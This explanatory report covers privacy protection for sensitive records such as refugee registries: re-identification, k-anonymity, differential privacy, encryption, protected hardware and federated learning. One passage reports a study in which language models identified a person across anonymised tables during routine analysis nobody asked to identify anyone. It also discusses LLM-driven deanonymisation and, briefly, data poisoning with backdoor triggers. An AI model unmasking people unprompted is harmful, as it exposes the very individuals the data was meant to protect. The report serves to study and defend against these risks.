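| Code | Village | Age of head | Household size | Medical condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 31 | 4 | HIV |
| 2 | A | 34 | 6 | HIV |
| 3 | B | 38 | 5 | HIV |
| 4 | C | 52 | 2 | Diabetes |
| 5 | C | 57 | 3 | None |
| 6 | D | 59 | 2 | Epilepsy |

A neighbour knows that the widow with five children is 34 and lives in village A. Only record 2 fits, so the neighbour learns that she has HIV.

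The agency could apply k-anonymity, a rule that each record must look the same as at least k−1 others on its identifying fields. To make the table 3-anonymous, it makes those fields less precise:

1. It replaces villages A and B with "North", and C and D with "South". Every record is still unique, because the ages all differ.
2. It replaces ages with ten-year bands. Records 4 and 6 now match each other, but the other four are still unique.
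3. It puts household sizes into two bands, 2–3 and 4–6. Every record now matches two others.

| District | Age of head | Household size | Conditions of the three households |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 30–39 | 4–6 | HIV, HIV, HIV |
| South | 50–59 | 2–3 | Diabetes, none, epilepsy |

The neighbour can no longer tell which northern record is the widow's, but all three list HIV, so he still learns her diagnosis. A stricter rule, l-diversity, also requires each group to contain at least l different sensitive values. The simplest way to meet it here is to merge all six records into one group covering ages 30 to 59 and both districts. The table would then be nearly useless for planning, and the neighbour would still learn that half the group has HIV. Coarser fields also make a targeting model less accurate, and researchers have measured this loss of accuracy in Togo.

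Publishing only totals can also reveal an individual's data. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company's six engineers earn a total of €550,000 and an internal report shows that five of them earn a combined €480,000, so the sixth earns €70,000.

### How few facts single someone out

In the 1990s the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney identified the governor of Massachusetts in medical records that a state agency had released without names. She compared the records with the voter list for the governor's city. Six voters shared his date of birth, three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in his postcode. Her work influenced the US rule known as Safe Harbor, which lets hospitals share records after removing 18 kinds of identifier (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, *Paradox of De-identification*, 2026).

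Sweeney also used 1990 census figures to estimate that 87% of the 248 million people in the US had a unique combination of sex, date of birth and postcode. Philippe Golle repeated the calculation with the 2000 census and got 63%.

Location data are more revealing. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye et al., 2013) analysed 15 months of phone records for 1.5 million people, which gave the hour and the nearest antenna for each call or text. Four of these points were enough to single out 95% of people. An attacker must know where someone was at four different times, but a neighbour or employer often does. The tracks alone can also reveal where someone lives and works. The EDPB gives the example of one-day tracks in which a phone spends the night in one building and the working day in another.

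In 2019 Luc Rocher, Julien Hendrickx and Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye built a statistical model to estimate how often a match between a person and a record is correct, and tested it on 210 populations. They concluded that 15 demographic facts would correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. This counters the common defence that a match might be somebody else because a dataset covers only part of the population. Evans points out in *Anonymous Until It Isn't* that the trade in de-identified health data depends on the assumption that people can't be reliably re-identified.

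The number of people matters as well. Suppose the facts an attacker knows can combine in 100,000 equally common ways, and the attacker picks at random among the records that match. With n people and p = 1/100,000, the share the attacker identifies correctly is

κ = (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) / (np)

In a camp of 1,000 people, κ is 99.5%. In a registry of 976,000, the size of Lebanon's, it is about 10%. Real combinations are not equally common, so *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) uses a two-parameter model to forecast κ in a large population from a small experiment. Some methods that work well in the laboratory fail at scale, so a test on a few hundred people can exaggerate the danger to a large registry, unless the attacker can first narrow the search to one village.

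### What language models have changed

These attacks used to need data organised in tables or a skilled investigator with plenty of time. Language models can carry them out cheaply using ordinary text. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their real identities. They summarised each user's posts, removed names and links, and asked a model with web search to identify the person. It identified 226 correctly and 25 incorrectly, at $1 to $4 per profile.

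In a larger test, the method was used to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000. With a threshold strict enough that 99% of the proposed matches were correct, it found the right account for 45.1% of the profiles. An older method that compares fixed attributes found 0.1%.

These rates may be too high for people who are hiding, because they probably reveal less than people who link their accounts openly. The team also tried to identify the scientists in 33 interviews that Anthropic had partly redacted before publishing. It judged nine identifications correct and two wrong, but had no list of true names to check against. People are much easier to identify when more of their text is available. When Lermen and colleagues matched people across film forums, accepting one wrong match in ten, they found 3.1% of those who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1%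 of those who had mentioned ten or more.

A model may identify someone even when nobody asked it to. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave models two invented tables of ten records each, one of them anonymised, with exactly one person in both. They asked for routine analysis, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 77% of 60 cases, and GPT-5 in 13%. Telling the models to protect privacy cut these rates to 7% and zero, but the models did somewhat worse on the task. Identifying someone would be harder in larger tables with several similar people. Still, an analyst who asks a model to compare a pseudonymised survey with a registry could learn who a respondent is without meaning to.

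Newer models can sometimes recognise an author without searching. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 55% of 15,000 anonymous peer reviews that had never been public. Success depended on how much of the author's writing was in the model's training data. This poses little threat to a refugee who has published nothing, but it could expose a doctor or caseworker who wrote the notes.

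The test closest to refugee testimony used 822 simulated interviews based on public information about real people. Libnanews' *IA and anonymity* reports that the best systems tried by researchers at Northeastern University identified about 400 of the speakers. The researchers then rewrote 143 of the interviews whose speakers had been easy to identify, leaving out more detail, and the average identification rate fell from 75.1% to 35.1%.

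### Notes, scans and fingerprints

Names are harder to remove from case notes than from tables, where they sit in a known column. They can appear anywhere in a note, and software that finds them in one hospital's notes may miss them in another's. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a trained model that found only 39% of the names in a set of nursing notes, while dictionary-based tools found 97%. Better results often come from tests that target fewer kinds of identifying information. *Morpheus* (2026) describes a test on 250 German clinical letters in which a language model removed 99.2% of the targeted text, but the targets did not include doctors' names or dates of care.

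Even when every name is removed, the remaining details can identify a person. "The only midwife in the village, who lost two sons in the March shelling" contains no name, but everyone nearby knows who she is.

Jiang and colleagues used a standard tool to remove identifiers from 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients at a New York hospital, then trained a small language model to predict six facts about each patient from what remained, including sex, borough and type of insurance. Its AUC for predicting the borough was 0.78, compared with 0.83 on the original notes. They then looked up every patient who matched the predictions and picked one at random. At best this found the right person 0.34% of the time, about 37 times the rate from guessing the most common answers. The risk per patient is low, and the test assumed the attacker had a database of all the patients. However, an attacker who knew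 anything else about someone would do better.

Maier (2026) is more optimistic in *The Text Beside the Image*. Maier's team ran 15 detectors on clinical documents and measured missed identifiers, re-identification and lost usefulness together. Maier concludes that pseudonymising clinical text has become "very safe" with enough detectors. An aid agency with notes in several languages would struggle to assemble anything comparable.

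Hospitals can remove the printed text and the patient's face from a scan, but sometimes the remaining anatomy identifies the patient. Maier points out that the written report accompanying the scan may also name the patient. Fingerprints and iris scans, which some agencies use to stop people registering twice, are even harder to anonymize. A stored fingerprint is useful only if it matches the same finger later, so any version that works also identifies its owner. The owner cannot replace the fingerprint if it leaks.

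### Invented records

No row of synthetic data belongs to a real person, and a partner can still use the data to test software or study common patterns. The data's privacy depends on the model that generates them. If only one woman in a district has ten children and a rare disease, a generator that memorised her record may reproduce it. A generator that smooths over rare cases protects her better, but it may hide the families an agency most needs to plan for.

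The EDPB suggests a test for cases where nobody can trace how an inference arises. The organisation produces the data twice, once with and once without one person's record, and checks whether an attacker could draw the same conclusion about that person both times. If the conclusion depends on the record, the data still relate to that person. Training the generator with differential privacy limits this dependence, but the added noise provides the protection and would also protect other kinds of output. Synthetic data can also pass on poisoned patterns, as in the attack by Mohus and colleagues that changed which features occurred together.

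### The legal test in the EU

Under the GDPR, data about a person are anonymous if nobody can identify the person by means "reasonably likely to be used". The chance of identification must be insignificant, but it need not be zero. In December 2024 the EDPB applied this standard to AI models in Opinion 28/2024. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting those data directly from the model and the chance of obtaining them through queries, intentionally or not, are both insignificant. A hospital would find it hard to claim that a model like the one Ronaghi and colleagues trained is anonymous, because that model copied passages from patients' notes.

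In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice decided a dispute about pseudonymised data. An EU agency that deals with failing banks had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors, and passed them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. *EU Court of Justice clarifies the concept of personal data* (Inside Privacy) explains that the court held that whether such data are personal depends on the circumstances, including whether the recipient can reasonably identify anyone. The same file can therefore be personal data for a hospital and anonymous for an independent research institute. It remains personal data when a contractor handles it on the hospital's behalf. The agency still had to inform the shareholders and creditors of any recipients of their comments, because it could identify the commenters when it collected the data.

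The European Commission then proposed narrowing the GDPR's definition of personal data, so that data would not become personal for their holder merely because a later recipient could identify someone. In February 2026, the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor objected that this went further than the court had, according to National Law Review's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that in October the member states agreed to keep the existing definition and add an article on pseudonymised data. This is a negotiating position, not law. Talks would begin only once the European Parliament had agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

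The EDPB's draft guidelines set three criteria. No record should be unique, nobody should be able to link a record to the same person's data elsewhere, and nobody should be able to infer something specific about a person from the data. The northern group in the 3-anonymous table meets the first criterion, because its three rows are identical, but fails the third. The agency would then have to consider who might obtain the table and know that the widow is in it.

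Many people could have reason to re-identify refugees' data. The EDPB says an organisation may have to consider neighbours, dishonest employees, criminals and foreign intelligence agencies. A legal ban on re-identification offers little protection against people willing to break it. The EDPB also expects AI agents to make re-identification cheaper, so data considered anonymous today may not remain so.

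### Harm to people whom nobody has identified

Suppose an agency publishes a map showing how many registered households in each district belong to a persecuted religious minority. Every count is in the hundreds and nobody can identify a single family, but an armed group could use the map to choose which district to attack. In 1942 the US Census Bureau gave the army counts of Japanese Americans by city block, without names, and the army used the counts to plan their removal to camps.

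k-anonymity does not prevent this, because it hides a person within a group and leaves the group visible. Nor does the EDPB's third criterion, which excludes conclusions drawn from general patterns in a population. Removing the religion column may not be enough if another field reveals the same thing. In the New York notes, diagnosis alone predicted a patient's borough slightly better than chance. An agency can publish larger areas or restrict who sees the map, but it has to ask what the data reveal about a community as well as about each person in it.

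### False records without names

Anonymisation does not directly prevent poisoning. Adding twenty invented households shifts the midpoint cut-off from 60 to 65 whether or not their records include names. Removing rare values might happen to delete a backdoor's trigger, but an attacker who knew the anonymisation rules could choose a common value as the trigger.

Anonymising data can also make a false record harder to trace. If an analyst doubts record 2 in the pseudonymised table, whoever holds the list of codes can send someone to visit the household. Once the agency has deleted that list and replaced villages with districts, nobody can check whether the family exists, whether it appears twice, or which interviewer entered it. However, the EDPB notes that deleting the originals promptly can count in an organisation's favour under privacy law. An agency could share only the anonymised table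 and keep the original under separate control, with a log of who entered each record, until it has finished checking for tampering, though the original could still be stolen during that time.

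## What does differential privacy guarantee?

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change what an organisation publishes. Like the EDPB's test for synthetic data, it compares results with and without one person's record, but it sets a numerical limit on the difference. That limit holds for every person and every possible dataset, whatever else the attacker knows.

Let D₁ and D₂ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. A procedure M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

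Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] + δ

One person's data can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε (e is about 2.718), plus a small allowance, δ. The limit works in both directions because D₁ and D₂ can swap places. With δ at zero, a probability can grow by about 10% when ε is 0.1, by a factor of about 2.7 when ε is 1, and by a factor of nearly 3,000 when ε is 8.

Differential privacy is a property of the procedure that produces a table, so nobody can check for it by looking at the published table. The procedure also has to involve chance. If an agency publishes an exact count of 1,200, that result is certain with the widow's household in the data and impossible without it, and no value of ε allows that difference.

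δ allows for rare events in which the ε limit fails. Near and Darais (2023), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, point out that a procedure could publish one random person's full record and still meet the definition if δ is more than 1 divided by the number of people. For a registry of 976,000 people, the commonly used δ of 0.00001 is large enough to permit this. Near and Darais therefore prefer variants of the definition that rule out such a failure. They wrote the draft for NIST, and NIST published the final version in March 2025 with more precise wording.

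### A count of 1,200 households

Suppose an agency reports that 1,200 households in a district include a disabled person. One family then moves away, and the next report gives 1,199. Anyone who knows that no other household left learns that someone in that family has a disability.

The Laplace mechanism prevents this by adding a random number to the count. Small numbers are the most likely, and the probability falls exponentially with size in both directions. The spread of the noise is

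b = sensitivity / ε

where sensitivity is the most that one household can change the answer. For a count of households it is 1, so at ε = 0.5, b is 2. The average error equals b, so the published figure is off by two households on average, or 0.17% of 1,200. It is within six households of the truth 95% of the time.

Suppose the agency publishes 1,203. The likelihood of that result is proportional to exp(−3/2) if the true count is 1,200, and to exp(−4/2) if it is 1,199. The ratio of the first likelihood to the second is e^0.5, or about 1.65, which is the maximum allowed for ε = 0.5. The result therefore gives the neighbour only slight evidence that the widow's household was in the count. The average size of the noise is 2 whatever the count, so a count of 20 would be off by 10% on average.

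### From ε to an attacker's success

The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Let S be all the outputs that would make the attacker say "this person was in the data". The probability of S when the person is in the data is the true positive rate, and its probability when the person is not is the false positive rate. Therefore

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

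Applying the same rule to the outputs that make the attacker say "not in the data" gives a second limit, which matters when ε is large. The table combines the two limits, with δ set to zero. Its last column uses the formula 1/(1 + e^(−ε)) from *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (Lowy, Li and colleagues, 2024). This is the largest share of guesses an attacker can get right when facing equal numbers of members and non-members.

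| ε | Most members an attack can find at a 1% false positive rate | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 62.2% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 88.1% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

At ε = 8 there is almost no guarantee. The first limit has an effect only when the false positive rate is below about 0.03%.

When δ is zero, the likelihood ratio in a membership attack cannot exceed e^ε. If the clinic in the earlier example had trained its model at ε = 1, the ratio could not have reached 11. An attacker who initially saw a 1% chance that a patient's record was in the training data could raise that estimate to at most 2.7%, and one who started at 50% could reach at most 73%.

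### One record or one person?

"One person's data" can mean one row of a table or everything the table holds about someone. This choice is called the unit of privacy, and Near and Darais consider it in many ways more important than ε.

A clinic might publish its number of visits at ε = 0.5, with enough noise to hide one visit. A patient who came 20 times changes the count by 20, so her protection is only that of ε = 20 × 0.5 = 10, which is almost none. To protect patients instead of visits, the clinic could count at most five visits from each person and add five times as much noise. The average error from the noise would rise from two visits to ten, and the total would leave out any visits beyond a patient's fifth.

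A monthly cap gives weaker protection because it hides what someone did in one month but may reveal a habit that continues all year. An aid registry with a row for each family member may need to treat the whole household as the unit, because showing that one child is registered usually shows that the parents are too. In free text, it is often unclear whose data a passage contains. For example, a case note about a widow may also describe her sons and the neighbour who threatened them.

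### Training with clipped gradients and noise

Noise can also go into the training of a model. The standard method changes how the computer adjusts the weights:

1. Choose a random batch of examples, giving every example the same small chance of selection.
2. For each example separately, calculate the gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change each weight to reduce the error on that example.
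3. Clip each gradient. If its overall length is above a limit, C, shrink it to C. With C = 1, a gradient of length 12 is divided by 12, and one of length 0.4 stays as it is.
4. Add the clipped gradients together, then add random noise to every number in the total.
5. Divide by the batch size and adjust the weights.
6. Add this step to a running account of the privacy loss, and stop before the total exceeds the chosen ε.

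As a formula, each step is

w ← w − (η / B) × (sum of clipped gradients + noise)

where w is the weights, B is the batch size and η sets how far the weights move. The noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ × C, and a larger σ gives a smaller ε.

Clipping caps how far one example can move the weights, so it plays the same role as sensitivity in the household count. Unusual records often produce long gradients, so clipping affects them most. However, clipping alone is not enough. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) planted email addresses and phone numbers in training data. With ordinary fine-tuning, one small Llama model revealed 64.4% of those that appeared ten times. With clipping but no noise, it revealed almost none of these but every one that appeared 50 times.

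Adding up the privacy loss from thousands of training steps would give a huge ε. More precise accounting gives a much lower total, because each example takes part in only a few steps and the worst case is very unlikely to occur at all of them. After training, people can query the model any number of times without increasing ε, because the queries use only the finished weights, not the training records.

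### What privately trained models achieve

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model with 1 billion weights that Google trained from scratch with differential privacy. The guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in 9 billion. Each of the 100,000 training steps used about 518,000 text sequences, because private training needs large batches to dilute the noise. The guarantee applies to individual sequences of 1,024 tokens. A long document can fill several sequences, and some documents appear up to seven times, with each copy counted separately. The guarantee therefore does not cover everything the data contains about one person.

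Google pretrained VaultGemma with differential privacy, then ran the usual 50-token memorisation test on about a million of its training samples and found no exact or approximate matches. Every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy had memorised some text. But VaultGemma performs only about as well as GPT-2, a model from 2019. Researchers were still using VaultGemma as their example of a privately pretrained model in late 2026.

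In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) studied false statements, another drawback of differential privacy. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on Wikipedia articles newer than its original training data. They had it write articles on the same subjects and measured the share of its claims that the real articles supported. The table lists their result alongside results from VaultGemma and the study by Noor and colleagues.

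| Model and task | ε | Unit protected | Private training | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, easy science questions | 2 | 1,024 tokens | 51.8% | 71.3% |
| VaultGemma, general knowledge | 2 | 1,024 tokens | 11.2% | 39.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another | 5 | One example | 73.8% | 86.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B, same task | 5 | One example | 47.4% | 78.8% |
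| GPT-J, supported claims in articles about AI | 8 | 512 tokens | 31.6% | 37.7% |

Gemma 3, the comparison model for VaultGemma, has a newer design, so privacy may not explain the whole gap between them. The losses in the third and fourth rows may also be larger than necessary, because Noor and colleagues used batches of only 64 examples and kept the same settings for private and ordinary training. Those settings made the comparison fair but did not suit private training.

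At ε = 8, GPT-J had learned nothing measurable about these subjects, since 32.9% of its claims were already supported before any fine-tuning. In another test, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts over 15 passes through the data. Without noise, it learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and at ε = 13 or below, the model did not learn even those facts. A training method that hides rare details hides both patients' secrets and rare side effects that doctors need to know about.

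Learning as much as possible from public text before using the private data can reduce the loss in model performance caused by differential privacy. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) describes a method for choosing which public text to use without revealing the private data. On a collection of company emails, with privacy measured per user at ε = 1, the method lowered the model's perplexity by about 13% compared with an equal mix of public sources.

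### Does a large ε protect anyone?

According to Near and Darais, experts broadly agree that an ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases. Many organisations have used values between 1 and 20, where the benefit is much less certain.

Critics say that a large ε guarantees almost nothing. Lowy and colleagues, who try to explain why large values work in practice, agree that an ε of 7 or above provides essentially no formal guarantee. *Stolen Memories* (2019) tested an attacker who had the model's weights and concluded that the practical benefits of a large ε "cannot be taken for granted". Near and Darais warn that weak guarantees can become "privacy theater", which looks like protection but provides little.

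Defenders of differential privacy point to attacks that fail even where the formal guarantee is too weak to rule them out. Noor and colleagues tried to extract 800 planted email addresses and phone numbers from four models, training each model three times at ε = 5. None of the 9,600 attempts succeeded. They also found no leaks at ε = 3 or ε = 8, and the window-based membership attack of Chen and colleagues did no better than chance. Some of the planted details appeared 50 times, and each copy counted as a separate example, so the formal ε for those details was about 50 × 5 = 250. That is too large to give a meaningful guarantee, yet the noise still kept the models from revealing them.

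Lowy and colleagues explain this by noting that the definition assumes an attacker who already has every record but one. They studied an attacker who knows only a pool of people, a random half of whom are in the data. For one standard procedure and some populations, an ε of 7.5 gave people the same protection from this attacker as an ε of 0.1 would give them from the worst-case attacker. No attack of this kind could correctly guess whether someone was in the data more than 52.5% of the time. The benefit shrank when the data contained unusual people, who are easier to detect.

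The defenders' evidence is a good reason to prefer a large ε to no noise at all, but it does not show that a large ε is as good as a small one. *LLM-CEG* (2026) reports the same measured protection at ε = 8 as at ε = 0.5 and recommends 8 because the model was more useful. But the attack may have been too weak to reveal a difference. Noor and colleagues tested models with only 1 to 2 billion weights, and their attacker made at most ten random attempts per secret. A small ε also limits attacks that nobody has invented yet. This matters for refugees because their former government may hold civil records on most of them, which would make it closer to the worst-case attacker than to the one Lowy and colleagues studied.

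The value of ε can also be misleading. Near and Darais show that the same guarantee can appear as ε = 1.45 with a δ of 0.01, or as ε = 4.39 with a δ of 10⁻²⁰. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *(ε, δ) Considered Harmful*, therefore recommend a different measure based on how hard it is to tell two bell curves apart. Comparing ε between methods is even less reliable. *Beyond Theoretical Bounds* (2026) tested software that rewrites text to hide its author's traits. Two methods with an ε of 1,000 or more had almost no measurable privacy loss, while others with a smaller ε leaked more. Those two methods also damaged the text more. An agency comparing products needs to know ε, δ and the unit of privacy, but Dibia, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *We Need a Standard*, report that organisations often do not fully disclose their guarantees.

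### Outside the guarantee

Differential privacy does not hide facts about groups. Removing any one family would hardly change the number of minority households in a district, so a map of those numbers would be almost as useful to an armed group after noise was added. Private training also does not necessarily prevent inferences like the one from warfarin doses, which work even on patients whose records were never in the data.

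Repeated releases weaken the protection. If an agency publishes a new count every week at ε = 0.5, a household that stays in the registry all year has a total ε of up to 26. If analysts could request the same count 100 times and get fresh noise each time, averaging the answers would usually give the exact number. The agency can prevent this by saving the first noisy answer and repeating it, which doesn't increase the total ε. For new questions, it has to set a privacy budget, which limits the total ε, and refuse further queries when the budget runs out. The noise in these releases doesn't protect any exact figures the agency publishes from the same records.

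Software can break a guarantee that is mathematically correct. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a small amount of noise can vanish when a program adds it to a very large number. If a query runs more slowly when a certain person is in the data, the delay reveals that person's presence. A table that lists only the medical conditions found in a camp shows that somebody there has each one, however noisy the counts are. The agency can prevent this by fixing the list of conditions in advance and publishing noisy counts for all of them, including those with no cases. Near and Darais advise organisations to use well-tested libraries instead of writing their own code.

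The guarantee also depends on the exact records being kept safe by whoever holds them. Households could avoid relying on the agency by adding noise to their own answers before sending them, but the errors would accumulate. In a district of 20,000 households, if each added Laplace noise to a yes/no answer at ε = 0.5, the total would be off by about 320 on average instead of two. The agency also couldn't tell which families needed help. It therefore has to keep exact records, and a thief who copies them gets the widow's file without noise.

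## What does encryption protect, and what does it leave exposed?

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. An agency can keep exact records, and a stolen copy is useless to a thief who cannot also use the key. How well this works depends on whether the data is in storage (at rest), travelling over a network (in transit) or inside a running program (in use).

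### Stored data and the Beacon breach

Encryption at rest protects disks and backup files, so someone who steals a disk from a server room can't read the data on it. But staff need to read the records, so the system decrypts them automatically for any account with permission, including one that an intruder has taken over.

This happened in July 2026 to Beacon, a company that holds databases for about 1,500 British voluntary organisations. *Healthcare and Victim Support Charities Affected by Beacon Cyber Incident* (Coker, 2026) lists several hospices and the charity Victim Support among those affected. Beacon (2026) traced the breach to a compromised access key, a credential that programs use in place of a username and password. The key gave access to the Amazon Web Services (AWS) account where Beacon stored the data. Beacon may have accidentally exposed the key in code files on the public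 web. The intruder was active for about an hour and a half on 27 July and copied the database backups.

The backups were encrypted, but Beacon first told its customers that the intruder might have been able to decrypt them. In its 12 August update, reproduced in Communication Matters' *Beacon Security Incident* (2026), Beacon said that the intruder had valid credentials, so AWS would have decrypted the files during the download without the intruder having to break the encryption.

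Whether the system held sensitive information depends on what each charity put into it. Coker reported that it held no sensitive patient information, but Nebula Design's *Your CRM provider has had a security incident* (2026) notes that attachments could include case notes, and that the British Deaf Association listed information about disability and health among the data affected. Even a name can be revealing when it appears in the database of an HIV or domestic abuse charity, and membership inference causes the same harm. Beacon believes the intruder took everything but cannot prove it because there are gaps in its logs. By 3 September it had seen no evidence that anyone had published or misused the data.

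A charity could have protected its attachments by encrypting them with a key it never gave to Beacon, but Beacon's software could not then have searched or displayed them.

### Data on the move, and data in memory

When a caseworker opens a file in a web browser, the browser and the server agree on a temporary key and use it to encrypt everything they exchange. A phone company or government that taps the line can see that the two are communicating, and roughly how much, but cannot read the content. The computers at both ends can still read it, so if the caseworker pastes notes from the file into an outside company's language model, the company receives readable text, however strong the encryption on the connection.

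A server normally has to decrypt data before processing it. During processing, the readable data is in the server's memory, where the cloud company or an intruder who controls the machine could copy it. Homomorphic encryption, multi-party computation and protected hardware are different ways to prevent this.

### Arithmetic on numbers that nobody can read

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Suppose a hospital's secret key is 997. To encrypt a number, the hospital adds a random multiple of the key:

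4 + (52 × 997) = 51,848

7 + (31 × 997) = 30,914

A cloud company that does not know the key adds the two encrypted numbers and returns 82,762. The hospital divides this by 997 and keeps the remainder, 11, which is the sum of 4 and 7. The company can also multiply the encrypted numbers to get 1,602,829,072, which leaves a remainder of 28, the product of 4 and 7.

Homomorphic encryption allows addition and multiplication on encrypted data, and a model's calculations are mostly additions and multiplications. A company can therefore run its model on a patient's encrypted record without seeing the record or the result. Only the hospital that encrypted the record can decrypt the result.

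This toy version would be easy to break, so real systems also add a small random error to each encrypted number. The errors grow with every calculation and would eventually overwhelm the answer. According to *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026), the server must therefore stop from time to time to reset them, a slow procedure called bootstrapping.

Language models still run very slowly on encrypted data. You, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *TurboFHE* that Llama-3-8B, a fairly small model, took 94.5 seconds to read an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens, or about 100 words, on one Nvidia H100, a powerful data-centre chip. On eight, it took 25.3 seconds. Writing an answer takes much longer. Yu and colleagues needed just under 100 seconds per token with the same model, so an answer of 100 tokens could take more than two and a half hours.

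Smaller models are closer to practical use. BERT-Base, which can sort text into categories, took 15 seconds on one H100 and about 5 seconds on eight. On an older chip, You and colleagues cut its time to 24.6 seconds, compared with the 602 seconds reported for an earlier system. A weighted sum like the Lebanese model would need far less computation, because the server only multiplies each encrypted fact by a weight that it can read.

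Multi-party computation splits each number between organisations that do not share what they hold. For example, an agency could split the age 34 into 812 and 222, which add up to 34 once the thousands digit is dropped. Each organisation gets one of the two numbers, which by itself reveals nothing about the age. To add up many people's ages, each organisation adds the numbers it holds, and they need to combine only the two totals.

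Multiplying two split numbers is harder, because the organisations have to exchange messages. Yu and colleagues note that running a language model this way requires either heavy communication or a third party that will not collude with the others. If the organisations pool their numbers, or an intruder breaks into every organisation's systems, the records become readable.

### Protected hardware

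A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer where a program can run without the machine's owner seeing its data. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that the processor keeps all other software out of this area, including the cloud company's operating system, and in many designs also encrypts the area's memory. The processor can produce an attestation, a signed report that shows which program is running and that the chip is genuine. A hospital can check this report before sending any records. The program works on decrypted data inside the processor, so it avoids the long delays of homomorphic encryption.

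Researchers have broken this protection with equipment that cost less than $1,000, where earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes the attack, which they made public in 2025. They put a small circuit board between a memory module and its slot and recorded the encrypted data that passed through. The chips always encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way, so the researchers could recognise repeated values and work out the secret key behind Intel's attestations. They could then sign false attestations, and a hospital that trusted one would send its records to an unprotected computer.

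*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes a different attack that uses $159 worth of parts. A circuit board makes the memory ignore some of the processor's instructions to store new data, so the processor later reads old data as if it were current. On Intel's TDX, the researchers used this to turn on a debugging mode that exposed a protected program's memory, and to forge attestations. The effect on AMD's equivalent was more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. Both companies replied that their products are not designed to withstand physical access.

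The flaws are in the chips, so software updates cannot simply remove them. A flaw in firmware, the built-in software that starts a machine, is easier to fix. In April 2026, ETH Zurich researchers revealed an attack on AMD's system that worked every time without physical access, and AMD released firmware updates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*.

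For now, the main defence against the physical attacks is a well-guarded building. Sakurai proposes that organisations issue certificates for their own machines, so that a customer can confirm a program is running in a particular company's data centre. The check takes only a few milliseconds. But the customer then has to trust that company's guards and technicians, which protected hardware was meant to make unnecessary. De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that the authorities could compel a company to give them access. This is a serious risk for an agency that holds records about people the authorities are looking for.

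### Sharing a model instead of records

In federated learning, a central server sends the current model to each site. Each site trains the model on its own records and sends back an update containing the resulting changes to the weights. The server averages the updates, applies the result to the model and starts another round.

The records stay where they are, but a site's update can reveal them. Take a weighted sum like the Lebanese model. If a site calculates its update from a single household, training by squared error gives

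number for the constant p₀ = 2 × error

number for each other weight = 2 × error × that fact about the household

Suppose the site uses only the widow's record and sends 0.6 for the constant, 3.6 for household size and 0.1 for the share of members with a disability. The server can divide the second and third numbers by the first to get 6 and 1/6, which means that the household has six members and one of them has a disability. The error must be 0.3, so the server can also calculate what the family told the survey team about its spending.

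If the update covers many households, the division gives only a weighted average of them. But an attacker can invent records, calculate the update they would produce, and adjust them until that update matches the real one. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), Zhu, Liu and Han used this method on neural networks and recovered small photographs almost exactly, in batches of up to eight. Larger batches make reconstruction harder, but a small clinic may not have enough records to fill one.

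### Three sites and a total of 20

Secure aggregation prevents the server from seeing any single site's update. Suppose the updates from sites A, B and C are the numbers 4, 7 and 9. A real update contains thousands or millions of numbers, and the sites would treat each one the same way.

Each pair of sites agrees on a random number, called a mask, that the server does not know. One site in the pair adds the mask and the other subtracts it. Here A and B choose 612, A and C choose 245, and B and C choose 830. If a result falls outside the range 0 to 999, the site adds or subtracts 1,000 until it fits.

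| Site | Its number | Masks | What it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | + 612 + 245 | 861 |
| B | 7 | − 612 + 830 | 225 |
| C | 9 | − 245 − 830 | 934 |

The server adds 861, 225 and 934 to get 2,020, and drops the thousands. Every mask has been added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel and leave 20, the true total. The masked numbers reveal nothing else about the three original numbers.

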